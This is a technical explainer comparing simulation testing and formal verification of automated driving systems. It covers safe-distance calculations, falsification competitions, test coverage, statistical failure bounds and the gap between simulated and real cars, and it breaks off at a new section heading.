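# Simulation testing and formal verification of automated driving: what each establishes, and how test failures correct formal models

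## The safety question and the two ways of answering it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. Before such a vehicle carries passengers, its manufacturer has to show that it drives safely, and engineers have two main ways to do this. In simulation testing, they run the driving software through chosen traffic situations in a virtual world and look for failures. In formal verification, they write a mathematical model of the car and its driving rule, then prove, often with a program called a theorem prover, that the model can never reach a collision.

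### The driving task and its limits

Engineers usually divide the software into four parts. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of what surrounds the car, with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The legal terms are broader. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an "operational function" controls the real-time motion of the vehicle, while a "tactical function" covers everything from perceiving the surroundings to deciding on a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

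Some systems have no such parts. In an end-to-end design, which Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) describe in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, a single neural network maps camera pixels directly to a driving command. The smallest of the four steering networks they examined has 5,152 neurons, whereas a rule for when to brake behind another car fits on a few lines. This is one reason why proofs about driving often concern planning and control and assume that perception works correctly.

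An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, and they design it only for those conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists rain, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road category among the conditions the car must recognise. The car must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the edge of its domain.

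A safety requirement has a definite meaning only inside such a domain. For automated valet parking, at no more than 30 km/h, the 2026 amendment requires the car to avoid all collisions with anything in or entering its path. On the open road, the EU rules require an automated car to avoid hitting a lead vehicle, even one braking as hard as it can, provided that no other vehicle has cut in between them. For the system as a whole, the standard is a level of risk, and the European Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. Showing how often things go wrong in traffic requires different evidence from showing that a certain kind of collision cannot happen.

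### Two cars in one lane

The lead-vehicle requirement is simple enough to work through by hand. Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane, each at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The lead car brakes, and the follower has to stop without hitting it. The example treats both cars as points, so a collision means the follower's position passes the lead car's.

The relevant quantities come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, a self-driving car developer, have used as the basis for their vehicle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) turns these rules into a formal model. The symbols below come from that model, and the values are illustrative.

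| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting speed of follower and lead car | v₁, v₂ | 25 m/s each |
| Follower's reaction time | ρ | 1 s |
| Follower's greatest acceleration before it reacts | a_maxAccel | 2 m/s² |
| Follower's braking once it reacts | a_minBrake | 4 m/s² |
| Lead car's hardest possible braking | a_maxBrake | 8 m/s² |

A safe gap has to allow for the worst case, in which the follower speeds up while the car in front brakes, because the RSS rule permits any behaviour within the follower's limits during the second before it reacts. The introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that no car could obey a rule that allowed no reaction time. It also explains that the two braking rates differ so that the follower can stop comfortably even when the lead car makes an emergency stop.

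Suppose the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². During its reaction time the follower covers

25 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 26 m

and reaches 27 m/s. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres, so the follower then needs

27² / (2 × 4) = 91.1 m

and 117.1 m in all. The lead car needs

25² / (2 × 6) = 52.1 m.

The initial gap must be at least the difference, which is 65.04 m. Comparing the two stopping points is enough here because the follower is faster than the lead car from the moment the lead car brakes until the follower stops, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end. If the initial gap is exactly 65.04 m, the two points come to rest in the same place, which the requirement permits.

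Nearly half of that distance is needed because the follower brakes more gently. If the follower also braked at 6 m/s², a gap of 34.7 m would be enough. The same steps with variables instead of numbers give the general safe-distance formula, which a theorem prover works with.

### One run and every run

If the cars start 70 m apart and the lead car again brakes at 6 m/s², the follower stops 5.0 m short of it and the test passes. This establishes an existential claim, that there is a run with these values in which no collision happens. The requirement is the universal claim that no collision happens in any run, whatever braking rate the lead car uses up to 8 m/s².

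A single failure refutes a universal claim. If the lead car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 44.6 m, and the follower would need to travel 2.5 m past that point to stop. The cars therefore collide, so 70 m is not a safe gap. A specific run that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample.

Passing tests does not prove that the follower is safe. At 70 m it passes when the lead vehicle brakes at 4, 5 and 6 m/s², and it would pass a hundred more tests between those values, yet it fails at any rate above about 6.6 m/s². Braking rates vary continuously, so any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many rates untried.

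Any sensible tester would go straight to 8 m/s², see the crash, and skip the other rates. If the follower passed at 8 m/s², the tester could fairly conclude that it would pass at every lower rate too, because a lead car that brakes harder is further back at every later moment, while the follower's worst case stays the same. This inference is a small mathematical proof about how the two cars move, and the test result extends to the lower rates only because of it.

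Calculating a steering network's error only in clear conditions and at full fog or glare can make the network look safe when its worst case lies in between. Ghalan and colleagues trained small neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For one network, trained only in clear conditions, they blended clear and foggy images of the same views along a road, on a scale from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). They calculated the average steering error that the fog causes as a fraction of the error that would use up the car's room in its lane, so a result above 1 exceeds the limit. On an urban road, the result was 0.69 at full fog but 1.01 at 0.41 on the scale. For low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at 0.60.

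The network left its lane on every lap the team drove in fog or low sun. Those laps used the full-strength conditions, so they do not confirm the failures predicted at intermediate strengths, which the team leaves to later driving tests.

A proof covers the whole range at once. Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, to prove that two cars obeying the RSS rule in one lane never collide. Their result holds for every starting speed, every positive reaction time and every choice of braking limits that meets the model's conditions, not only for the values in the table. The logic they used has a notation for each kind of claim. If α is a program describing how the cars behave and P is a condition such as "the follower has not passed the lead car", then [α]P means P holds in every state the program can reach, and ⟨α⟩P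 means P holds in at least one.

Such a theorem covers every run of a model, which is a mathematical description of the system's quantities, what the controller may do with them, and how they change over time. The model in the two-car example includes positions, speeds and accelerations, but not tyre friction or cameras. If wet brakes deliver less than 4 m/s², the theorem is still true, but the real car may crash. Strauss and Mitsch write that verification ensures the safety of all situations "in a model of physics", while testing supplies evidence that the model behaves as its makers expect.

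### Describing what to test

Before running a test, engineers have to specify the driving situation they want. A scenario describes that situation, covering the road, the other road users and how they behave over time. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) build the concept of a scenario from scenes, which are snapshots of the surroundings at one moment.

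A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example "both cars at 25 m/s, 70 m apart, lead car brakes at 6 m/s²". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as gaps from 40 to 100 m and lead braking from 0 to 8 m/s², from which a tester picks concrete scenarios. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists two further levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary words ("the car in front brakes hard"). An abstract scenario states formal constraints without parameter ranges, for example that the lead car brakes because a pedestrian has stepped out.

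Neurohr and colleagues point out that the word "concrete" can mean either a complete record of how everybody moved or only the starting scene together with models of the participants. Before a test, engineers can have only the second, because the test is meant to find out how the follower moves. They fix everything else and let the driving software determine the follower's motion.

Under the EU rules, manufacturers must support the assumptions behind the ranges they choose, for instance with driving data or accident records. For critical situations, they should not limit themselves to values already in a database. If a manufacturer had only recorded lead cars braking at up to 6 m/s², and tested only up to that figure, the follower at 70 m would look safe.

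Coverage is how much of the space of possible situations a set of tests or a proof accounts for. Each test of a concrete scenario covers one point in that space. A proof can cover an entire logical scenario, but only for the property it proves and only for what the model represents.

### Three levels of checking

Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, arrange the available methods in three levels: proofs about a design, tests in simulation, and experiments with test rigs or real vehicles. They see the main trade-off as one between coverage and realism.

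A proof about a design applies to a model of that design. In the two-car example, the model consists of two points and a braking rule, and the proof can cover every gap, speed and braking rate that the model allows. However, engineers typically prove one property at a time, because proofs about several together quickly become complicated. Each proof also rests on assumptions that engineers cannot check within the proof itself.

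Simulation tests the software in a virtual world. Here, the actual braking code receives simulated sensor data and drives a simulated car behind a simulated lead vehicle. Engineers can check many requirements in the same run, and they may find that an assumption behind a proof is wrong. Suppose the proof is based on a reaction time of 1 s, but the code takes 1.3 s. The follower then needs 129.4 m to stop instead of 117.1 m, so a gap of 65 m is more than 12 m too short.

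All this depends on the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real car and its surroundings. Schwammberger and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulator can lead engineers to believe that a property holds when it doesn't, so they want simulated behaviour checked against physical test data. The term also applies to formal models. For example, a model that ignores wet roads has low fidelity in the rain.

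Physical tests use the real vehicle, with its own brakes, tyres and sensors, so testers don't have to assume anything about the car. But each result applies only to the conditions on that day, and the tests are expensive. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that an automated car would have to drive about 6.62 billion km to show, with ordinary statistical confidence, that it improves on a road's rate of one fatal accident per 662 million km.

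In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate safety through a combination of simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual tools are credible. One part of the package, UN Regulation 185, was still provisional after the vote. A United Nations notice (2026) gives a six-month period before the regulation counts as adopted. In November the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506. *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (Highways News) describes it as the first international scheme for judging whether a virtual test environment can be trusted. Neither news report mentions formal proof among the evidence that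 manufacturers must provide.

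## How simulation tests find failures, and how much a pass covers

To test driving software in simulation, engineers write a logical scenario, pick concrete values from its ranges, let the software drive, and score the run. They use the result to pick new values and repeat the process until they find a failure or complete the planned number of runs.

### Running and judging a test

Suppose the two cars in the running example now start 50 m apart. In the logical scenario, both drive at 25 m/s and the lead car brakes at a constant rate between 0 and 8 m/s². Only this rate varies, so one number defines each concrete scenario. Suppose also that the follower's software always does the worst that the RSS rule permits, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second and then braking at 4 m/s².

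The software drives in a closed loop. At each time step, the simulator sends it a description of the surroundings, the software returns its commands, and the simulator calculates where every vehicle will be a fraction of a second later. Replaying a recorded drive would not show the effects of those commands, because the gap to the lead car would shrink as it did in the original drive, however hard the software braked.

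A program called an oracle then checks the run against the requirements. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four open-source autopilots with an oracle that checks for collisions and traffic violations, such as stopping inside an intersection. The results depend heavily on what the oracle checks. An oracle that checks only for collisions will always pass a car that never moves, because such a car never hits anything in front of it.

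Tests should also be repeatable, but tests of real driving software often aren't. In Autoware, one of the four autopilots, the order in which modules exchange data depends on how fast each one happens to run. Li and colleagues forced Autoware's modules into a strict order, switched off multithreading in Baidu's Apollo, and fixed the random settings in the autopilots that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The strict order makes their Autoware results repeatable, but those results show only one of the ways Autoware might behave.

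### Turning a requirement into a number

A verdict of "pass" or "fail" gives a tester little help in choosing the next test. Most search tools therefore calculate a robustness value, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. For a requirement to keep a certain gap, it is

robustness = smallest gap during the run − required gap.

A negative value means the run broke the requirement. In the two-car example, the cars are points and may touch, so the required gap is zero and the robustness is the smallest gap.

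| Lead car's braking | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 44.0 m | pass |
| 3 m/s² | 35.0 m | pass |
| 4 m/s² | 11.0 m | pass |
| 5 m/s² | −4.6 m | fail |

The first three verdicts are identical, but robustness falls quickly as the lead car brakes harder, so the tester can see where to look for a failure. Falsification is an automated search that varies the test inputs to make robustness as small as possible and stops at the first negative value. To find the limit, a tester can then repeatedly halve the interval between the last pass and the first failure. Robustness is 2.3 m when the lead car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and −1.3 m at 4.75 m/s². Further halving puts the limit at about 4.65 m/s², below which the follower always stops in time and above which it always crashes.

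Engineers write more complicated requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each part of a formula has a rule for computing robustness. For "always", the tool takes the minimum over the time interval, because a single violation breaks the requirement. For "at some point", it takes the maximum, because the condition only has to hold once. For "A and B", it takes the smaller of the two values. The tool applies these rules from the innermost part outward to get one number for the whole formula.

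The search is also much harder in practice than with one braking rate. If a test can change the lead car's throttle and brake every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, the search covers 40 numbers. Robustness may have many local minima, and a search can get stuck at one above zero while a failure exists elsewhere. If a falsification tool stops without finding a counterexample, there may still be one.

### The 2026 falsification competition

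Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition on verifying systems that mix software and physical motion. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's falsification results. Eight tools took part, and the organisers added plain random testing for comparison. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams ran the experiments on their own computers. In one version of the contest, they could choose the shape of the input signals within given limits. In the other, the rules fixed it, for example by allowing the throttle to change only every 5 seconds.

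Several of the benchmarks model cars or parts of cars. In the automatic transmission model, the tool controls throttle and brake, and the requirements limit speed, engine speed and gear changes. Another benchmark models an engine's fuel controller. The benchmark closest to the two-car example is "chasing cars", a line of five cars in which the tool controls the first and a fixed algorithm controls the other four. One requirement is that all four gaps between the cars stay above 7.5 for the first 50 seconds.

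The tools search in different ways. CRLFal trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement. ATheNA combines robustness with a second score that an engineer writes for each problem. ForeSee handles requirements that mix quantities on different scales. A gap of 500 in engine revolutions and a gap of 5 in speed are hard to compare, and taking the smaller number can hide the larger gap, so ForeSee selects individual parts of the requirement to work on.

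The table gives the number of trials out of ten in which a tool found a failure under the fixed input shapes. The average number of simulations in the successful trials is in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) |
| Chasing cars: gap between cars 4 and 5 never exceeds 40 | 10 (16) | 10 (33) | 10 (5) | 10 (39) |
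| Chasing cars: gap between cars 4 and 5 keeps returning to at least 8 for 5 s | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | 8 (523) |
| Chasing cars: all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 6 (397) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) | 10 (102) |

For the second requirement, random testing was faster than two of the three search tools. Search helps little when failures are common. But random testing found no violations of the speed limit in up to 15,000 runs, while CRLFal needed about 31 runs on average to find one. A tester with only the random results might well have concluded that the car could not exceed the limit.

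The quickest tool on the speed-limit requirement was GLLMPro, a new tool that uses a large language model (GPT-5, from August 2025) to suggest inputs. It succeeded on its first simulation in all ten trials. Its prompts keep the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", which probably help the model choose inputs that make the car go too fast. GLLMPro did worse on a more complex chasing-cars requirement about how one gap affects another. It succeeded in seven trials and took 251 simulations on average, while random testing succeeded in all ten and took 37. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, partly because some tools need a lot of tuning for each problem and not all of them attempted every requirement.

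A reported failure may be wrong, so the organisers check that each submitted input lies within the permitted ranges and independently check the verdict and the robustness value. The tool FalCAuN samples signals only at separate moments, so it can miss what happens between them, and the organisers could not confirm some of the failures it reported. An engineer would call such a result a spurious counterexample, because it comes from the approximation and would not occur in the system itself.

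Other disagreements had more mundane causes, such as rounding. In one fuel-controller test, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO kept it just below that limit, but the file format rounded the value up to 61.2, which made the test invalid. The organisers also intend to look for bugs in their own checker.

Part-X is the only algorithm in the competition designed to provide useful information when it finds no failure. It divides the input space into regions, samples each of them, and estimates what share of the whole space leads to failures. For the third requirement in the table, it found no failures and estimated that share at zero, with a 95% confidence interval that was also zero at both ends. CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures for that requirement in eight trials out of ten. For the fourth requirement, the interval was again zero at both ends, although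 Part-X had itself found failures in all ten trials. The estimate can therefore be zero even when a tiny region of the space leads to failures. Khandait and colleagues publish these intervals without analysing them in depth, and an engineer should not treat them as a guarantee.

### Failures that are the car's fault

A search for crashes will find many that no driver could avoid. Suppose the follower can brake at no more than 4 m/s². If a test places it 10 m behind a lead car that brakes at 8 m/s², the follower will crash even if it reacts instantly, because it needs 78.1 m to stop and has only 49.1 m. Failing the software for this crash would be a false rejection.

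Such cases are common in published work. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from several testing tools. One tool, AV-Fuzzer, produced 192 accidents, and a manual review attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. Repetition can also inflate the counts. Another tool, DoppelTest, reported 52 scenarios with accidents, but only four were meaningfully different. The rest varied in details that did not affect what the car should do.

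The opposite error is a false acceptance, where the car passes a test that didn't require it to do anything. If two cars approach a merge at the same speed and one is much further away, they will miss each other even if neither driver is paying attention. Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues tried to place tests exactly at the boundary between situations where the car under test can go safely and those where it can't. The car needs to merge, change lanes or cross a junction, and can either wait or go. Another vehicle with priority approaches at the speed limit, and a third is stopped in the road beyond. The researchers used each autopilot's own braking and acceleration figures to calculate the shortest distances to the other two vehicles at which going is still safe.

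In their figures for Apollo, the car approaches a yield sign at 5 m/s and is 6.1 m from the junction, just enough to stop. To cross, it must cover those 6.1 m plus the 24 m junction, about 30 m in all. Accelerating normally, Apollo takes 3.8 s and reaches 11.1 m/s. A vehicle approaching at 80 km/h travels about 84 m in that time, so it must be at least that far away. The stationary vehicle beyond the junction must leave enough room for Apollo to brake from 11.1 m/s, which takes roughly 20 m. If both distances exceed these minimums, a safe crossing exists, and a crash is Apollo's fault.

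The team then varied the two distances between 0 and 320 m, first in steps of 40 m and then in finer steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going. Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. The team chose the tests for their difficulty, so this rate does not estimate how often the autopilots would fail in traffic. Defects were most frequent at crossings with yield signs, where half of the tests revealed one. The LGSVL autopilot had accidents in 31.6% of merging tests and Apollo in 0.8%.

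The detailed results also show that a dangerous range can be very narrow. In one set of tests, the LGSVL car started from rest at a yield sign. When the approaching vehicle was up to 44.4 m away, the car waited, but inside the junction. At 45.0 m it drove into the other vehicle, and at 45.6 m the other vehicle drove into it. From 46.3 m it got through without a collision. All the collisions therefore lie within a range of less than 2 m, which a tester picking distances at random between 0 and 320 m would hit, on average, at most once in about 170 tries.

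Autoware had no defects in the lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. If only safety is measured, this is a perfect score, but the car would be stuck behind any parked lorry. The researchers list this kind of excessive caution separately, as a loss of performance.

### When a hard test passes and an easier one fails

In the two-car example, a pass at 8 m/s² implies a pass at every lower braking rate because the follower always behaves the same way. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues examined whether the same inference holds for real driving software. They added four autopilots that rely on end-to-end neural networks (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) to the original four.

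The researchers call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test means it will also pass easier tests of the same kind, for example when the other vehicles are further away. Five of the eight autopilots were not rational. All four neural autopilots sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier case after passing a harder one, in between 1.7% and 7.3% of tests in the scenario types where the problem appeared. Apollo did the same in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. In 12.7% of its merging tests, Apollo waited even though it had gone ahead safely in a tighter situation. LMDrive merged successfully in front of a vehicle 35 m away, but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, which should have made no difference.

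A related property, which the researchers call determinacy, concerns tests that start halfway through a manoeuvre. In one test, the CARLA autopilot approached an intersection at 5 m/s with another vehicle 27.6 m away and crossed safely. Partway through, after 2.7 m, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was 20.75 m away. When the researchers started a new test with exactly these values, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided.

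Braking has the same problem. Apollo needs 50.0 m to stop from 20 m/s, and it covers the last 20.4 m of that after slowing to 15 m/s. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m to stop. According to the 2024 study, this is because Apollo's braking rate depends on the time since braking began as well as on speed. Seven of the eight autopilots lacked determinacy in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration.

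These results undermine a great deal of test planning, because testers rely on one test to stand for others. The equations for constant braking justify this for a follower that brakes at a fixed 4 m/s², but they don't apply to Apollo, so a tester who wants to know whether the car can stop from 15 m/s has to test that case separately. The researchers recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, though they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee that an end-to-end neural network is rational.

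### What a run of passes establishes

Without a rule that carries results from one test to another, testers can fall back on statistics. They draw scenarios at random, according to how often each occurs in traffic, and count the failures. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the lead car brakes harder than 4.65 m/s² in 1 run out of 10,000. With a 50 m gap, this is also the rate at which the follower crashes. If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all pass is

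(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1/10,000 and n = 1,000, the probability of seeing no failure is 0.905, so a thousand random runs catch the fault only about 9.5% of the time.

In practice the tester knows n but not p, and wants to know how large p could be. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

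p ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, a thousand passes put the failure rate below about 0.3%, which is still thirty times the true rate in the example. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. In the competition, 15,000 random runs of the transmission model produced no failures. That puts the failure rate below about 0.02%, but it does not rule out the failures that CRLFal found.

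Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many hours of testing without a failure. Demonstrating the European Commission's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours would take about 30 million hours without a death. Li and colleagues say the required reliability is around one failure per hundred million hours of operation, which would take 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate.

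The bound holds only for the distribution the tester drew the runs from. If lead cars in another city brake harder than 4.65 m/s² in 1 run out of 100, the follower will crash a hundred times as often there, and 30,000 passes under the old distribution do not rule this out. Runs from a falsification search don't count towards n, because the search picks them for being dangerous. If the developers change the software, the old passes are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different program. All of this assumes that the simulated car behaves like the real one.

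### Four kinds of coverage

Random sampling measures coverage by probability. A situation that makes up 5% of traffic makes up about 5% of the tests, so the share of runs that fail is an estimate of how often the car will fail on the road. But most runs are uneventful, so a tester needs around a million of them to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%.

Rare-event simulation estimates the same failure rate with fewer runs. One common technique, importance sampling, makes dangerous cases artificially frequent and corrects for this afterwards. In the two-car example, the tester could let the lead car brake harder than 4.65 m/s² in half of the runs instead of 1 in 10,000, keeping the relative frequencies within each group unchanged. Each crash then counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash, which is the ratio of the true probability to the artificial one. Out of 1,000 runs about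 500 would fail, and

500 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1/10,000.

The typical error is about 3%. Plain random sampling would need roughly ten million runs to do as well.

The example is unrealistically easy, because the tester already knows where the failures are. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used a method that finds them. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts the sampling towards similar cases, and repeats. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. They tested a neural network driving on a simulated motorway among other cars, whose behaviour they had modelled on recordings of American motorway traffic. The method produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as random sampling, which is useful but far less than the ten-thousandfold gain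 in the two-car example.

Another technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. A near miss might occur in 1 in 10 runs, a closer one in 1 in 10 of those, and so on. After four such steps, the tester reaches an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without waiting for anything rarer than 1 in 10.

Both techniques depend on the assumed traffic distribution, because the final correction uses it. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only to the extent that road conditions and other drivers' behaviour can be estimated from data. If the recordings contain no lead car that brakes at 7 m/s², the model may give such braking a probability close to zero, and a crash involving it would then add almost nothing to the estimate. The search can also miss a whole group of failures if its early batches contain nothing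 similar.

Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of conditions have been tested, regardless of how likely they are. A tester might list weather, light, road type, traffic density and the manoeuvre of the nearest car, with four options for each. There are 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests can include every pair of options from different categories. Testing every pair works well for finding faults that appear when two conditions coincide, such as rain at night, but it can miss faults that require three.

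*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this approach to test Apollo's planning software. The team took one set of categories from the program's code, which sorts traffic into "scenes" such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. They could test 30 of the 80 possible transitions between scenes. They combined these with 32 ways one other car might get in the way, defined by its position and manoeuvre. A search then varied the details. Out of 20,635 tests, 520 showed hazardous behaviour, which the team traced to 15 causes. In a separate nine-hour comparison, the full method found ten distinct faults, while purely random testing found four and nothing new after the third hour.

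Some failures result from very specific combinations of events. In one, the car fails to change lanes before a right turn and plans a new route just after its front has crossed the stop line. The software then no longer treats the car as being at a stop sign. It had already placed a virtual wall at the line to make the car stop, and only the stop-sign part of the program can remove that wall, so the car stays there permanently. Random traffic would rarely produce this sequence, but a tester who works through the transitions one by one has a good chance of finding it.

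However, categories can be too coarse. "A car directly ahead slows down in its lane" is one of the 32 behaviours. In the two-car example, it includes braking at 4 m/s², where the follower is safe, and at 5 m/s², where it crashes. The behaviour would count as tested after a single pass at 4 m/s².

Code coverage, which measures how much of the program runs during the tests, has a similar limit. The follower's braking code runs in the same way whether or not the car stops in time, so a single passing run would cover all of it. Coverage is still good for finding neglected code. Kim and colleagues reached 83.6% of the functions and 63.2% of the decision outcomes in the parts of the planner they examined. They noticed, for instance, that when turning right at traffic lights, the car never entered the stage in which it should creep forward, because its speed was always above the threshold for skipping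 that stage.

One method, which Li and colleagues used on the autopilots, is to test critical configurations, the situations at the edge of what the car can handle. Coverage here means the share of solvable situations that the tested edge cases account for. In the two-car example, one test at 8 m/s² would cover the whole range of braking rates. This method needs by far the fewest tests of the four, and it needs no traffic data. However, it doesn't measure how often the car will meet such situations, and passing a hard case implies passing easier ones only if the software is rational and determinate, which none of the eight autopilots is.

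The method also covers only the types of situation that somebody has analysed. Li and colleagues restrict their tests to normal operating conditions, in which other road users obey the rules and there are no temporary construction sites. This lets them confidently attribute a failure to the car. But real roads have construction sites, and people will discover some situations only once the cars are in service.

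### Evidence from the road

Before large fleets were in service, it seemed doubtful that road testing alone could show whether automated cars were reliable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. O'Kelly and colleagues report the result as hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. Li and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion miles from the same work, for a test with 95% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reliability.

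Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of one fatal accident per 662 million km. On a road with that rate, an automated fleet would have to drive about 2 billion km without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse. Kalra and Paddock's calculation was a strong argument for simulation when test fleets were small.

Fleets have since become large enough to answer part of the question. In November 2026, the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in several American cities. The company's own analysis, which covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are frequent enough to compare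 over that distance, but fatal crashes are much rarer. On a road as safe as the one in Ghalan and colleagues' estimate, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over 270 million miles.

A fleet that performs well on average can still have serious trouble in an unusual situation. Fortune also reported that on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of them had no fix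 yet.

Waymo may have simulated closed roads before the freeway incidents, since a car can pass a simulated closure and still fail at a real one with different cones, signs or police cars. The incidents show that people can discover an important failure without a crash. A count of injury crashes would leave them out, and so would a simulation that checked only for collisions. To catch them in a test, engineers would need a scenario with a closed road and a written requirement that the car stay out of it.

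## How far simulated results hold for real cars

A pass or a failure in simulation is a result about a simulated car, and it may not hold for the real one. Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. If the simulated world is easier to drive in than the real one, the car can pass tests that it would fail on the road. If it is harder, engineers can get spurious counterexamples and spend time on faults that the car doesn't have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these outcomes false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*.

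A survey covered 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. About three quarters of them tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic situations, other road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor data and safety outcomes, so it is often unclear whether a more realistic simulator also gives more accurate test verdicts.

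### Five sources of error

A simulator calculates the car's motion from a model of its brakes, tyres and engine, and errors in this model can hide real crashes or predict crashes that would not happen. Suppose the two cars in the running example start 70 m apart and the simulated follower brakes at 4 m/s². When the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², the simulated follower needs 117.1 m to stop and ends up 5.0 m behind it. If the real brakes manage only 3.5 m/s², the real follower needs 130.1 m and crashes. If they manage 5 m/s², the real follower needs only 98.9 m and stops in time even when the lead car brakes at 7 m/s², although the simulated follower crashes in that case.

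Simulated sensor data is often cleaner than real data. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the software the exact position of every obstacle, so the tests can't reveal perception failures. Rendered images can also cause false failures, because a neural network trained on real photographs may misread a simulated road that looks artificial.

Simulated road users can also give way too readily or react too little. If other drivers always give way, the tested car can cut in dangerously without ever causing a crash. If they ignore the tested car, they run into it where a human driver would have braked. This is common in replayed traffic. A car that followed 20 m behind in the recording repeats its recorded motion, so it hits the tested car from behind if that car brakes earlier than the original one did.

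The computers running a simulation can introduce timing errors. A simulator can pause the virtual world while the driving software calculates, which hides the effect of slow code. An overloaded test computer delivers commands late, so a car that would be safe on the road may crash in the simulation. In the two-car example, each extra tenth of a second before the follower brakes adds about 4 m to its stopping distance, because the car keeps accelerating during the delay and then has to brake from a higher speed.

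Simulators calculate motion in short steps (numerical integration), which introduces an error even if the physics is right. The simplest methods treat the speed as constant during each step. Suppose the following car brakes from 27 m/s at 4 m/s², which takes 91.1 m, and the steps last 0.15 s. A simulator that uses the speed at the start of each step makes the distance 2.0 m too long, which can create a false failure. One that uses the speed at the end makes it 2.0 m too short, which can hide a real failure. The errors largely cancel when two cars brake in the same simulation, but not when the obstacle is a parked lorry. Long steps can also cause crashes directly, because the controller gets fewer chances to react.

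### A pedestrian on a test track

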